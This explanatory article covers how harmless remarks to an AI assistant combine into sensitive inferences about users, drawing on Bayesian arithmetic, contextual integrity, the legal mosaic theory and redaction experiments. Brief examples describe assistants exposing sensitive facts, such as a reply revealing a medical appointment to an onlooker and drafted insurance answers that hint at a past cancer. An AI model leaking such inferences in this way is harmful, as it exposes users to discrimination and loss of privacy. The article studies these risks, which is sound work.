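# Detecting sensitive inferences about users that build up over a conversation

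## How harmless remarks combine into a sensitive inference

People bring AI assistants such as ChatGPT their recipes, work emails, travel plans and medical worries, often for months. A person or program that reads the accumulated messages can work out things the user never wrote down, such as an illness or a lack of health insurance. Privacy researchers use the term attribute inference for working out a fact about a person from text that may not state it. A sensitive attribute is a fact whose exposure can bring discrimination, danger or other harm, such as health, citizenship or sexual orientation. The evidence for such a fact may be spread across many messages, each harmless by itself. Lawyers call this effect the mosaic theory, a name that comes from disputes over government secrets.

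In one conversation, an invented user, Robin, asks an assistant what to eat for a queasy stomach in the mornings. Robin then asks for a polite way to turn down wine at a team dinner without starting a discussion about it. Next, Robin pastes in a deli's cheese list and asks which cheeses use pasteurised milk. Finally, Robin asks whether a ski resort is likely to move a February booking to the following winter. Robin never mentions a pregnancy, and each request has an ordinary explanation (a stomach bug, an early start the next day, a fussy guest, a bad knee). A colleague who overheard only one request would think nothing of it, but someone who read all four would probably guess that Robin is pregnant.

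A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, and a user turn is the message alone. A session is one continuous conversation, such as Robin's evening conversation, and Robin may have hundreds of sessions with the same assistant. The record is whatever the system keeps about Robin afterwards, which may be full transcripts or only the summaries in an assistant's memory. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studies agents with persistent memory and has a model try to infer a user's attributes from summaries alone. Every five sessions, the model receives all the summaries so far and picks a value for each of 24 items, with "undetermined" as an option.

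A turn-level check is a filter or test that evaluates each message without the earlier ones. A conversation-level check evaluates the accumulated turns together, in one session or across several. A turn-level check labels each of the four messages from Robin's evening "harmless", and each label is reasonable on its own.

### The arithmetic of weak clues

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

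$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often pregnant users send a message like this than other users do. A ratio of 1 means the message is no evidence either way. Suppose 2% of the assistant's users are pregnant, so the odds start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Suppose also that Robin's four requests have ratios of 4, 3, 5 and 3. These numbers are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from data.

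| Robin's request | Likelihood ratio | Probability from this request alone | Probability from all requests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food for queasy mornings | 4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Turning down wine | 3 | 6% | 20% |
| Pasteurised cheese | 5 | 9% | 55% |
| Moving the ski trip | 3 | 6% | 79% |

The four ratios multiply to 180, which raises the odds of pregnancy from 1:49 to 180:49, a probability of about 79%. The cheese question is the strongest of the four clues, but by itself it raises the probability to only about 9%. An operator could set a turn-level check to flag messages at 9%, but about nine in ten of the people it flagged for the cheese question would not be pregnant.

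Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent among pregnant users and, separately, among everyone else. Within each group, knowing about the queasy mornings must not change how likely the wine request is. That is doubtful, because many people with a bad stomach avoid wine whether or not they are pregnant, so an observer who already knows about the stomach learns less from the wine request. If the wine request adds nothing, its ratio drops from 3 to 1, the product drops to 60, and the probability falls from 79% to 55%. If it adds a little, with a ratio of 1.5, the probability is 65%. If one cause lies behind all three requests about food and drink, and their combined ratio is no more than the 5 of the cheese question, the probability is only 23% even with the ski trip. An observer who counted the three requests as independent evidence would still put it at 79%.

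### Clues that add up and facts that link

Dependence between turns can also make them much stronger evidence together than the product of their separate ratios implies. Suppose another user asks for a reminder about an appointment on Thursday in suite 410 of an office building. A week later, the same user pastes in the building's tenant directory and asks for it as a spreadsheet. The directory lists an oncology clinic in suite 410. People visit offices for many reasons, so the appointment alone has a ratio of about 1 for cancer. The directory alone also has a ratio of about 1, because it isn't about the user. A method that scored each turn separately and multiplied the scores would get a combined ratio of about 1, even though a person who read both turns would be almost sure that the user has cancer.

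Harmless facts could be combined into sensitive inferences long before chatbots existed. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) retells an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later, a guest greets the priest warmly and mentions that he was the priest's first confessor. Neither remark alone exposes the guest, but anyone who heard both knows he is a murderer. In the 1980s, US agencies deliberately did something similar when they compared lists of welfare recipients with lists of federal employees to find names that appeared on both, which suggested fraud even though appearing on only one list was unremarkable.

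Both patterns differ from the case in which a single message reveals the fact. A user who asks which heartburn tablets are safe at twenty weeks has revealed a pregnancy without using the word. A filter that searches for "pregnant" will miss it, but the remedy is to interpret single messages better, because there was nothing to combine. It is easy to attribute such misses to accumulation by mistake, because a fact that is never stated outright sounds like one that only the whole conversation reveals.

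*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) uses the term "compositional leakage" for cases such as a calendar entry, an earlier conversation and some later recommendations that jointly reveal a course of medical treatment. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) contrasts compositional harm with cumulative risk. A reviewer who looks at one step can see and correct some of the danger when risk is cumulative, but would rightly find nothing wrong with any single step when harm is compositional. The paper is about whether companies act lawfully and doesn't discuss probabilities, but the contrast applies fairly well here. A sensitive enough turn-level check could register the cheese question, which raises the odds fivefold, but would have nothing to detect in the appointment in suite 410.

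To catch links between remarks, a check has to consider the remarks together. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) does this by prompting a model to write an "evidence chain" for each attribute. The model gathers the explicit, implicit and contextual cues scattered through a text and explains how they lead to the conclusion together.

### What counts as aggregate-only

Adding clues and linked facts both produce what can be called an aggregate-only inference. The definition needs a confidence threshold, written here as $\tau$. For an attribute $a$ and turns $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the inference is aggregate-only at $\tau$ if

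$$P(a \mid t_1, \dots, t_n) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad P(a \mid t_i) < \tau \ \text{ for every single turn } t_i.$$

An inference is aggregate-only if the turns together clear the threshold but no single turn does. The inference that Robin is pregnant is aggregate-only at a threshold of 75%. At 80% it no longer qualifies, because the whole record reaches only 79%. It also fails to qualify at 5%, because any one of the four requests would clear that threshold alone.

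So a stricter threshold can shrink the count of aggregate-only inferences or enlarge it. Two more invented users make this visible:

| Inference | Strongest single turn | All turns | At 50% | At 60% | At 75% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin is pregnant | 9% | 79% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Second user has no health insurance | 55% | 90% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Third user has a chronic illness | 30% | 65% | yes | yes | no | no |
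| Aggregate-only inferences | | | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The three records stay the same, but the count goes from two to three, back to two, and then to one. A statement such as "a third of the inferences came only from the combination" therefore means very little without the threshold. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, make a related complaint about AI inference in general. If a model gives an 80% probability that a person has some trait, a cut-off of 79% turns this into a "yes" and a cut-off of 81% into a "no", and people pick the cut-off. They regard that choice as essentially arbitrary when a model ties a complex trait to whatever data was available, such as depression to the colours of someone's photographs. Their broader argument is against the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". If that were true, the second column of the table would be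 high for every attribute, and there is no good reason to assume so.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) use the word "aggregation" in a different sense. In *Position*, they list "attribute aggregation" among five kinds of privacy incident, meaning that a model searches the web and finds exact facts already written down about somebody, such as a pet's name. They classify working out an unstated fact separately, as attribute inference.

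### Who draws the inference

The probabilities in the definition depend on the observer, because observers differ in how much of the record they see and what they knew beforehand. They also need different levels of confidence before they act. A pram seller might advertise to Robin at a probability of 20%, which is reached by the second request, while a court should require a much higher probability.

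The assistant is the closest observer, and it can see the whole session. It may use what it infers only to give a better answer, but problems arise when its behavior reveals the inference to other people who are present. Salha-Galvan and Xu call what a system works out "inferential leakage" and what others can learn from its output "behavioral leakage." In their example, a user asks "What should I do this morning?" and the assistant's reply mentions a sensitive medical appointment. A colleague looking at the same screen would then learn about the appointment.

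The company that operates the assistant can read across sessions, and it may have commercial reasons to. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that OpenAI added advertising to its European Union privacy policy in August 2026. For users of the Free and Go plans, generic ads draw on the context of the current chat, along with location, time of day and type of device. Personalised ads, which require consent, also draw on earlier chats. How much can build up depends on how long the operator keeps the chats. Mireshghallah and Li noted that in September 2025 Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who do not opt out of having their chats used for training. The likely harm from an operator is that it treats users differently based on profiles they have never seen. A well-known precedent is the US retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant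 customers. Nissenbaum attributes the shock partly to the fact that an ordinary department store could do this.

Some people obtain the logs legitimately. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) mentions researchers and users of public datasets, who usually receive logs without names and other identifiers. Others get them through accidental exposure. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 370,000 conversations with the Grok chatbot that became readable through public links. Logs are also used in court cases. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 US cases in two years that involved chatbot histories. That is few for a country that size, but the consequences for the person concerned can be severe. A prosecutor or a blackmailer also reads differently from an advertiser, because they have the entire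 history, a particular suspicion and plenty of time.

When an assistant sends emails or fills in forms for its user, the recipient can also make inferences about the user, but sees only what the assistant sends. *InferPriv* (2026) uses a second AI system to model the recipient. This system sees a single outgoing message, without the task or the user's stored memories, and makes up to three guesses at a private attribute of the user. A guess must go beyond the visible request, so "needs transport" does not count.

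People who receive an agent's messages see little of the user's information, but they often know the user. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a system for checking an agent's planned messages, treats it as a separate route to a violation when the agent leaves out a protected fact but the recipient deduces it from the context and what they already knew. Suppose Robin's assistant writes to a manager about a team trip, asks for pasteurised cheese only, and adds that Robin will skip the skiing. A stranger who initially put the chance that Robin is pregnant at 2% would raise it to 23% after reading the message. A manager who already suspected it and put the chance at 10% would raise it to 63%. At a threshold of 50%, the message supports an aggregate-only inference for the manager but not for the stranger.

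KC and colleagues give a longer example, also invented. A cancer survivor, whose national law lets them withhold a past diagnosis from insurers, tells a chatbot with memory turned on that they fear the cancer will return. Later they ask it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot drafts answers that never mention cancer but do refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The applicant submits these answers, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk, even though the insurer never had access to the chatbot. KC and colleagues hold that each step is lawful on its own, but they acknowledge that someone could object to the second step and say that notes from a conversation about fear should not have been used in an insurance form.

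### When an inference does harm

That objection rests on contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this view, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, not secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. A full description of a flow includes the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence or with consent. Robin can tell a midwife about the pregnancy without any loss of privacy. If only the recipient changes, to Robin's manager, sharing the same fact may breach a norm. *Say Something Else* (2026) makes much the same point with a detail that is suitable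 to share with a close friend but risky to share with a manager. The norms can also be challenged. Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are sound, then weighs them against the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. A doctor may therefore have to report an infectious disease regardless of the patient's wishes.

So a correct inference can be harmless, and even welcome. If the assistant guesses that Robin is pregnant and marks the risky cheeses more carefully, the guess has served its purpose without leaving the conversation that produced it. Salha-Galvan and Xu say that inference is not inherently a privacy violation, since personalisation depends on it. They see a problem when a system derives sensitive knowledge beyond what the task needs or the user would reasonably expect, and especially when it keeps that knowledge, carries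 it into other settings or uses it against the user.

Nissenbaum argues that the norms for toiletries and vitamins do not cover a pregnancy inferred from them, and that, if anything, the stricter norms for pregnancy should also apply to the toiletries. Companies tend to assume instead that if they obtained shopping data properly, they may use whatever they infer from it on the same terms. By Nissenbaum's standard, Robin's willingness to discuss cheese with an assistant does not determine who may learn of a pregnancy. Robin is also badly placed to object. People think they are shopping while the system may be estimating their health, and *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) points out that they cannot judge whether a flow of information is appropriate when they do not know what is being inferred.

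A wrong inference can also do harm. Even if every number in the example were right, an observer who treated each user with Robin's record as pregnant would be wrong about one in five of them. Some of those people might be having chemotherapy, which can also cause nausea and rule out alcohol, unpasteurised cheese and a ski holiday. An employer who denies Robin a promotion because of a supposed pregnancy does harm whether or not Robin is pregnant. Zaman and Garimella had a language model guess the age, gender and country of people who had donated their chat histories. They found that the model's errors followed stereotypes. It exposed users who fit the stereotypes and misdescribed those who did not, including women with technical interests.

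## Government secrecy: when unclassified facts are classified together

The US government has a written rule for facts that are harmless individually but damaging together. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration's order on classifying information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, lets an official classify a compilation even when every item in it is unclassified (section 1.7(e)). The federal regulation *§ 1203.302* defines a compilation as "an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items of information".

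A CIA staff list shows why officials want such a rule. In February 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had sent the White House an unclassified email listing everyone it had hired in the previous two years by first name and last initial. Former officials worried that the list would leak. An entry such as "Anna K." doesn't identify anyone on its own, but a foreign intelligence service might work out who she is by combining it with graduation lists, social media profiles and photographs of cars entering CIA headquarters. CIA officers learn from their first day that separate pieces of information can combine to disclose sensitive intelligence, as Fredman (2025) explained in *The 'Mosaic' Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries*.

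### The test in the order

Section 1.7(e) refers back to the order's general standards for classification. Put together, they make a test with five conditions:

1. Every item in the compilation is unclassified on its own.
2. The items together reveal an additional association or relationship.
3. No individual item already reveals it.
4. The government owns or controls the information, and it falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or foreign relations.
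5. An official with classification authority reasonably expects disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Conditions 2 and 3 are close to the definition of an aggregate-only inference, but the order sets no threshold for how confident a reader must be before an item "reveals" something. Its wording fits the appointment in suite 410 better than Robin's requests, each of which reveals a little of the pregnancy. Conditions 4 and 5 have no counterpart in the arithmetic. An official must name a harm as well as an inference, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. Officials also may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

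The order still appears to be in force as of December 2026. In August, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the federal office that supervises classification, said in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the current rules come from the order. The compilation rule had the same wording in the previous order, Executive Order 13292, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the Chief of Naval Operations had told Navy classifiers to pay more attention to the rule.

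Some classification specialists think the rule is a mistake. They argue that if the assembled items reveal a secret, at least one of them was sensitive all along and should have been classified at the start. This would be easier to enforce, because nobody can really supervise which unclassified papers end up in the same folder. But someone would have to foresee the combination, and in Robin's case that would mean treating a question about cheese as sensitive medical information.

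### Four cases about secrets

Disputes over combined facts usually reach US judges through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that lets anyone request federal records. Agencies can refuse requests under the law's exemptions, including Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* reproduces its text. The mosaic argument, however, entered the law through a dispute over a former CIA officer's book.

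Victor Marchetti, who had signed secrecy agreements with the CIA, left the agency in 1969 and by 1972 was preparing a book and a magazine article about it. The government sued to stop him from publishing secrets. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court required him to submit his writing to the CIA before publication and let the agency cut classified material that was not already public. The judges declined to review whether the CIA had been right to classify any particular item. They reasoned that recognizing the importance of one item often requires knowing many others, and that judges don't know enough about foreign intelligence to do this. Marchetti's book came out in 1974 with blank spaces in place of the CIA's cuts.

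In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's (NSA) interception of their overseas messages. The government refused to confirm or deny whose messages the NSA had collected, invoking the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep evidence out of a trial. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal. A foreign analyst who learned whose messages the NSA had picked up could begin to work out which communication channels it monitored, even though a yes or no about one protester may look harmless. The court compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic". Without the confirmation, the protesters could not prove their case, and their claims over the interceptions failed.

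The Supreme Court took up the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Between 1953 and 1966, under the name MKULTRA, the CIA had paid for research on controlling human behaviour at 80 universities and other institutions. Two people working for the advocacy group Public Citizen requested the names of the institutions and the researchers. The CIA named the 59 institutions that had agreed to be named, but withheld the other 21 and all the individual researchers. The Court allowed this because it counted the researchers as "intelligence sources", which a 1947 law required the CIA's director to protect, and accepted that an observer could identify a researcher from the name of the university. It also quoted *Marchetti*: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view. The D.C. Circuit quoted the same sentence in a 2010 ruling on location tracking, as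 emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* points out.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government detained hundreds of people. Civil liberties groups requested their names and the dates, places and reasons for their detention. A trial judge ordered the government to release the names of the detainees and their lawyers. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit reversed that order 2–1, citing the exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could interfere with an investigation. Officials had argued that a full list would help terrorist groups map the investigation. The detainees were free to discuss their own cases, but the majority thought a complete list could still confirm to a group which of its members the government had caught. Judge David Tatel dissented, arguing that the court had accepted the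 government's claims too readily.

The inference in *Sims* is easy to follow. If the CIA names a university, a reader can look up who did that kind of research there in the 1950s and find that only a few people fit. The inference in the detainee case is much looser. It depends on what an unidentified reader already knows, and the government applied it to every detainee, including those with no link to terrorism. Both agencies won, and a court that accepts the looser argument has little reason to require one as specific as the CIA's.

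### When the compilation harms a private person

*Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989) concerned compiled facts about a private citizen. A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company had won defence contracts, allegedly with a corrupt congressman's help. The FBI released the records of the three who had died but withheld that of Charles Medico, who was alive. Such a record, or "rap sheet", lists a person's arrests, charges and convictions, most of which are already public in a courthouse or police station. The Supreme Court still let the FBI withhold it, because releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. The Court saw "a vast difference" between a computerised summary in one place and papers that someone might find by searching courthouses across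 the country, and it said the scattered papers had "practical obscurity".

Each entry in a rap sheet is damaging by itself, so no one has to infer anything from the compilation. Compiling the entries only makes them easier to find, cutting a search that might have taken months to a minute. The case therefore doesn't fit the definition of an aggregate-only inference, and it would also fail condition 3 of the compilation test. It still matters for chat records, because a user who mentioned an illness once, in a conversation two years ago, has some practical obscurity until a program summarises the whole history.

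A lesser-known dispute is closer to Robin's situation. A journalist asked the Navy for records of the drugs it supplied to the doctor's office that treats members of Congress. A trial judge borrowed the mosaic reasoning of the intelligence cases and sided with the Navy. According to a Department of Justice summary, the judge thought that one prescription "could be the missing link" for someone with fragmented knowledge of a member's health. The D.C. Circuit was stricter with the Navy in *Arieff v. Department of the Navy* (1983), in effect asking how probable the inference was. It found that a list of drugs for a large pool of patients created a "mere possibility" that someone would learn a particular patient's condition, which was not enough to justify withholding the list.

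### Pozen's objection and the government's reply

Judges rarely ask that question in national security cases, which was the complaint of David Pozen, then a law student, in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, published by the Yale Law Journal in December 2005. Pozen accepts that facts combine. The abstract, which FreeGovInfo posted under the heading *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, calls the theory "essentially valid". But it goes on to call the ways in which agencies have applied it unfalsifiable, open to abuse and overbreadth, and in tension with FOIA. (That law puts the burden of proof on the agency and tells judges to decide the matter afresh.)

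In a 2005 interview with WNYC Studios, Pozen argued that the mosaic theory has no natural limit, because any fact could become dangerous when combined with some other fact. The requester can hardly refute it, because the agency refers to unknown adversaries who might use the information in unknown ways. This makes the theory attractive to an agency whose other grounds for withholding are weak. Judges then defer to the agency. Pozen thinks they shouldn't trust an agency more because it invokes a "mosaic", since every secrecy case involves combining facts.

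Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft* (2002), in which an appeals court let the government close a whole category of deportation hearings without looking at what any one hearing might reveal. Paraphrasing the government's case, the court said it could not see the mosaic. Pozen found this "kind of crazy" because he saw no reason a court should be less able to see it than anyone else. That same year, in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, another appeals court rejected the same argument about the same kind of hearings because the government could use it to close any public hearing.

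By Pozen's count, only one FOIA requester had ever defeated a mosaic claim. The journalist Josh Gerstein had asked how often the FBI used search warrants that it could initially keep secret from their targets. The government replied that adversaries could adapt if they learned the pattern of use, and the judge didn't believe it. Pozen also noted that the government wins nearly all national security cases, so one can't tell from his count how much of its success it owes to the mosaic argument. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, says the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but people usually offer it as an argument for doing something. Pallitto (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, found the government using the idea both to keep information from the public and to justify gathering more of it.

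The government reasonably replies that a judge cannot tell what an adversary already knows. Robin's manager, who already had a suspicion, could infer more than a stranger from the same message. An agency that studies a foreign intelligence service probably has a better idea than a judge of what that service already knows. If the agency explained its reasoning in open court, the explanation might give the adversary the information it lacks.

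But the agency can explain itself to the judge in private, and courts accept secret affidavits. An agency that doesn't know what its adversaries hold also has no firm basis for claiming that one more record would give them enough to work out the secret. Pozen thinks courts should defer to plausible claims without "abdicating their review role".

Some later courts have insisted on this. The FBI once withheld all its internal notes on how it had handled requests for investigative files over the previous 25 years. The federal trial court in Washington (D.D.C.) rejected this policy as inconsistent with FOIA, and the FBI then defended a narrower one covering its "no records" replies, according to the court's 2017 ruling in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), a dispute over records about the FBI's own use of the mosaic theory, the D.C. Circuit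 found that the bureau had not adequately explained its decisions. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for the power to withhold many unclassified records, as CBS News reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. It would then not have to show that those records reveal anything in combination.

### What would make a mosaic claim testable

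An agency could make its claim testable by specifying, at least to the judge, the secret, the record it wants to withhold, and the other facts it believes the adversary has. Two skilled analysts who don't know the secret could then try to work it out, one from those other facts alone and the other with the disputed record as well. If only the second succeeds, the result supports the agency's claim. If both succeed, withholding the record protects very little. If both fail, the mosaic may not exist, though a foreign service with more time could still do better, and no experiment can fully answer that part of the government's reply.

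The analysts' wrong answers also matter. People who know there is a secret to find tend to find one, so some of the files should contain none. When an agency declassifies a secret after decades, historians can also check whether anyone could have pieced it together from what the agency had already released, and whether anyone did.

### Automating the search for dangerous combinations

Rollings and Oard (2025), in *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, ran the with-and-without comparison on computers, using public facts in place of secrets. They begin with a real failure, in which the government released a 1987 message to Colin Powell twice with different passages blacked out. One version mentions talks about restructuring Egypt's debt. The other omits any mention of Egypt but includes a question about whether US aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. A reader with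 both versions and a 1984 newspaper report that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered ship through the Suez Canal can see that the message was about offering debt relief in return for passage.

Comparing a document with everything already public is much harder than comparing two versions of the same document, and reviewers are short of time. The panel that hears final appeals on declassification had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, according to ISOO. The Defense Department has started to automate parts of the work with a new system for managing its growing volume of classified material, Federal News Network reported in *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

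Rollings and Oard divide information into a public set, which nobody can take back, and a review set, which an official might release. A program they call the evaluator tries to infer a secret from both sets. A second program, the nominator, picks something in the review set to redact. The redaction works if the evaluator could infer the secret before it but not after.

For text, they used HotpotQA, a collection of "multi-hop" questions that people wrote to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They treated 4,000 answers as secrets. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, including the two essential ones. They used one essential paragraph as the review set and treated the other nine paragraphs as public. They then deleted each sentence of the review paragraph in turn and checked whether the evaluator still got the answer.

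| Evaluator | Secrets inferred, of 4,000 | One redaction stops it | No single redaction stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever, a specialised system | 2,722 | 639 | 2,083 |
| GPT-4o, one-sentence prompt | 2,370 | 990 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3 70B, one-sentence prompt | 1,935 | 1,032 | 903 |
| An older neural network | 1,697 | 261 | 1,436 |

About three-quarters of the strongest system's correct inferences, then, could not be prevented by any single deletion. Some of these are not really mosaics. The model may know the answer from its training, the public paragraphs may be enough by themselves, or several sentences under review may each reveal the answer. The experiment also lacks a run with the review paragraph alone, so it can't show that an inference needed the combination, which is condition 3 of the order's test. One sign that many did not is that a crude program that only searched the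 review paragraph for the answer's own words achieved over a third of the possible protection against most of the evaluators. This could only work where the answer was written there in full.

Choosing what to redact was a separate skill from making the inference. When GPT-4o had to identify the sentence behind its answer, deleting that sentence prevented the inference in 54% of the cases where some deletion would have, which Rollings and Oard consider no better than chance. Beam Retriever's redactions worked in 94% of such cases against Beam Retriever itself, but achieved less than a third of the possible protection against GPT-4o. GPT-4o's best redactions achieved 45% of the possible protection against Beam Retriever. A reviewer who tests a release against one program therefore learns fairly little about what a different reader could infer from it.

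Their other experiment used a knowledge graph, a network of facts in the form "Jack Lemmon – starred in – The Apartment". If a public graph also records that the film won an award for its lead actor, a program can infer that Lemmon won it. They took 4,245 such facts, set aside 150 as secrets, put a third of the rest under review and treated the remainder as public. Three programs then ranked each secret among 100 false alternatives. With $r_i$ as the rank of secret $i$ before a redaction and $r'_i$ as its rank afterwards, the measures are

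$$\text{exposure} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150} \frac{1}{r_i}, \qquad \text{reduction} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left(\frac{1}{r_i}-\frac{1}{r'_i}\right).$$

Moving a secret from first place to second therefore counts for 0.5, and from tenth to eleventh for only 0.009. The strongest program had an average exposure of 0.395, and removing the most revealing fact for each secret lowered it by just 0.012. The results varied widely between secrets. All three programs could infer 21 of the 150 secrets from the public facts alone, and none could infer 46 of them even with all the facts. For another 35, no single redaction helped. For the remaining 48, about a third, withholding one fact made a difference to at least one program.

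The share depends on which secrets the researchers chose. It rose from 48 to 72 when they chose secrets that clustered around the same people and things, as real secrets probably do. Real secrets would make a better test, but the researchers point out that others might wait decades for permission to see the data. They also tried only one redaction at a time, and they make no guarantees about other programs. That limitation matters now because GPT-4o is several generations old, and their results suggest that larger models infer more and are harder to stop. They leave policymakers to decide how much risk is acceptable, because only releasing nothing would remove it entirely.

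## Location tracking: from counting days to protecting any amount

In the secrecy cases, the government usually argued that individually harmless facts become dangerous when combined. Since 2010, people tracked by the police have used the same argument against the government, claiming that a month of ordinary car journeys reveals things that no single journey does. Courts came to accept much of this argument. Then the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended protection to two hours of location data, and for phones, at least, protection no longer depends on the amount of data.

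Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police conduct a "search" when they physically intrude on a person's property to get information, or when they intrude on something the person tries to keep private and that society accepts as reasonably private. Police generally need a warrant for a search, and a judge may issue one only if there is "probable cause", meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime.

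| Case | Court | What the police used | Amount of tracking | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Supreme Court | Beeper in a car | One trip | No |
| *Maynard* (2010) | D.C. Circuit | GPS device on a car | 28 days | Yes |
| *Jones* (2012), the same case on appeal | Supreme Court | GPS device on a car | 28 days | Yes, because of a trespass |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Supreme Court | Phone company records | 7 days | Yes |
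| *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle* (2021) | Fourth Circuit | Aerial images of Baltimore | Most of the city by day, kept for 45 days | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Supreme Court | Google's location records | 2 hours | Yes |

### From one trip to a month

In *Knotts*, officers used a simple radio transmitter called a beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have watched the car go by. The defendant objected that this would let the police follow any citizen. The justices answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if technology ever allowed more sophisticated surveillance.

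In 2005, police in Washington attached a GPS device to a car that Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, was driving, and recorded its movements for 28 days. Prosecutors relied on *Knotts* because Jones, too, had driven on public roads. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Maynard*.

The judges found that Jones had not actually exposed his month of movements to the public. Any passer-by could see one trip, but they thought the likelihood of anyone observing them all was "effectively nil". They also rejected the idea that he had exposed the month "constructively" by making every trip in public view. *Privacy Expectations in the Use of GPS Tracking Devices* (2010) explains that they cited the Supreme Court's decision about FBI rap sheets on this point. The whole can reveal more than the parts, because it shows what a person does repeatedly, what they never do, and what they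 do in sequence. An observer learns little from a woman's one visit to a gynaecologist, but if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later, most observers will conclude that she is pregnant. Robin's evening with the assistant allowed the same kind of inference. Absences are perhaps the most interesting item on the court's list, because only a fairly complete record can show, for example, that somebody hasn't been to church all month.

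The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case. Chief Judge David Sentelle dissented from that decision in *USA v. Jones*, arguing that movements do not become hidden from the public merely because no one person sees them all. A driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, he added, and any number of zeros still add up to zero. His argument was about legal expectations rather than evidence. Trips can combine into a revealing picture, as the appointment in suite 410 showed, but that doesn't by itself show that the Constitution protects the picture.

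The Supreme Court ruled for Jones in 2012 on a narrower ground, that the police had trespassed on the car when they attached the device. But five justices, in two separate opinions, thought that long tracking invaded his privacy. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, said the police had "surely" crossed the line before four weeks were up, but not when they crossed it. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that nobody had explained why four weeks was too long. Gray and Citron (2013), in *A Shattered Looking Glass*, called *Jones* a "landmark non-decision" and defined the mosaic theory, in this setting, as the view that people can reasonably expect privacy in certain quantities of information even if they can't in the individual parts.

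### Kerr's objections and a search for the threshold

Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, became the theory's best-known critic. In *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Kerr asked how much surveillance is enough to count as a search. Courts were already giving answers that were hard to reconcile. In *United States v. Cuevas-Perez* (2011), the Seventh Circuit upheld the warrantless tracking of a car for 60 hours, during which police received its position every four minutes. An officer planning ten days of tracking could learn very little from that case and *Maynard*.

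Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, also asks which pieces of surveillance a court should count together. He points out that before *Jones*, judges had always evaluated each step of an investigation individually. Once they evaluate steps as a group, they need a rule for which steps to include. Suppose detectives watch a house for a week, follow a car by GPS for a week and obtain a week of phone records. A court could count that as three short pieces of surveillance or one long one. The choice is harder still if two agencies did the work or if months passed between the steps.

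The remaining objection is that under the mosaic theory, a series of lawful steps becomes a search at some point, and the officer may not learn when until a judge decides years later. The traditional method lets an officer know before acting whether a step is a search. Kerr concluded that courts should reject the mosaic theory and keep this step-by-step method.

Builders of a conversation-level check for an AI assistant face much the same questions. They have to choose a threshold and decide whether messages sent months apart count together. The check also has to act before the sensitive inference becomes possible, since a warning afterwards is of limited use.

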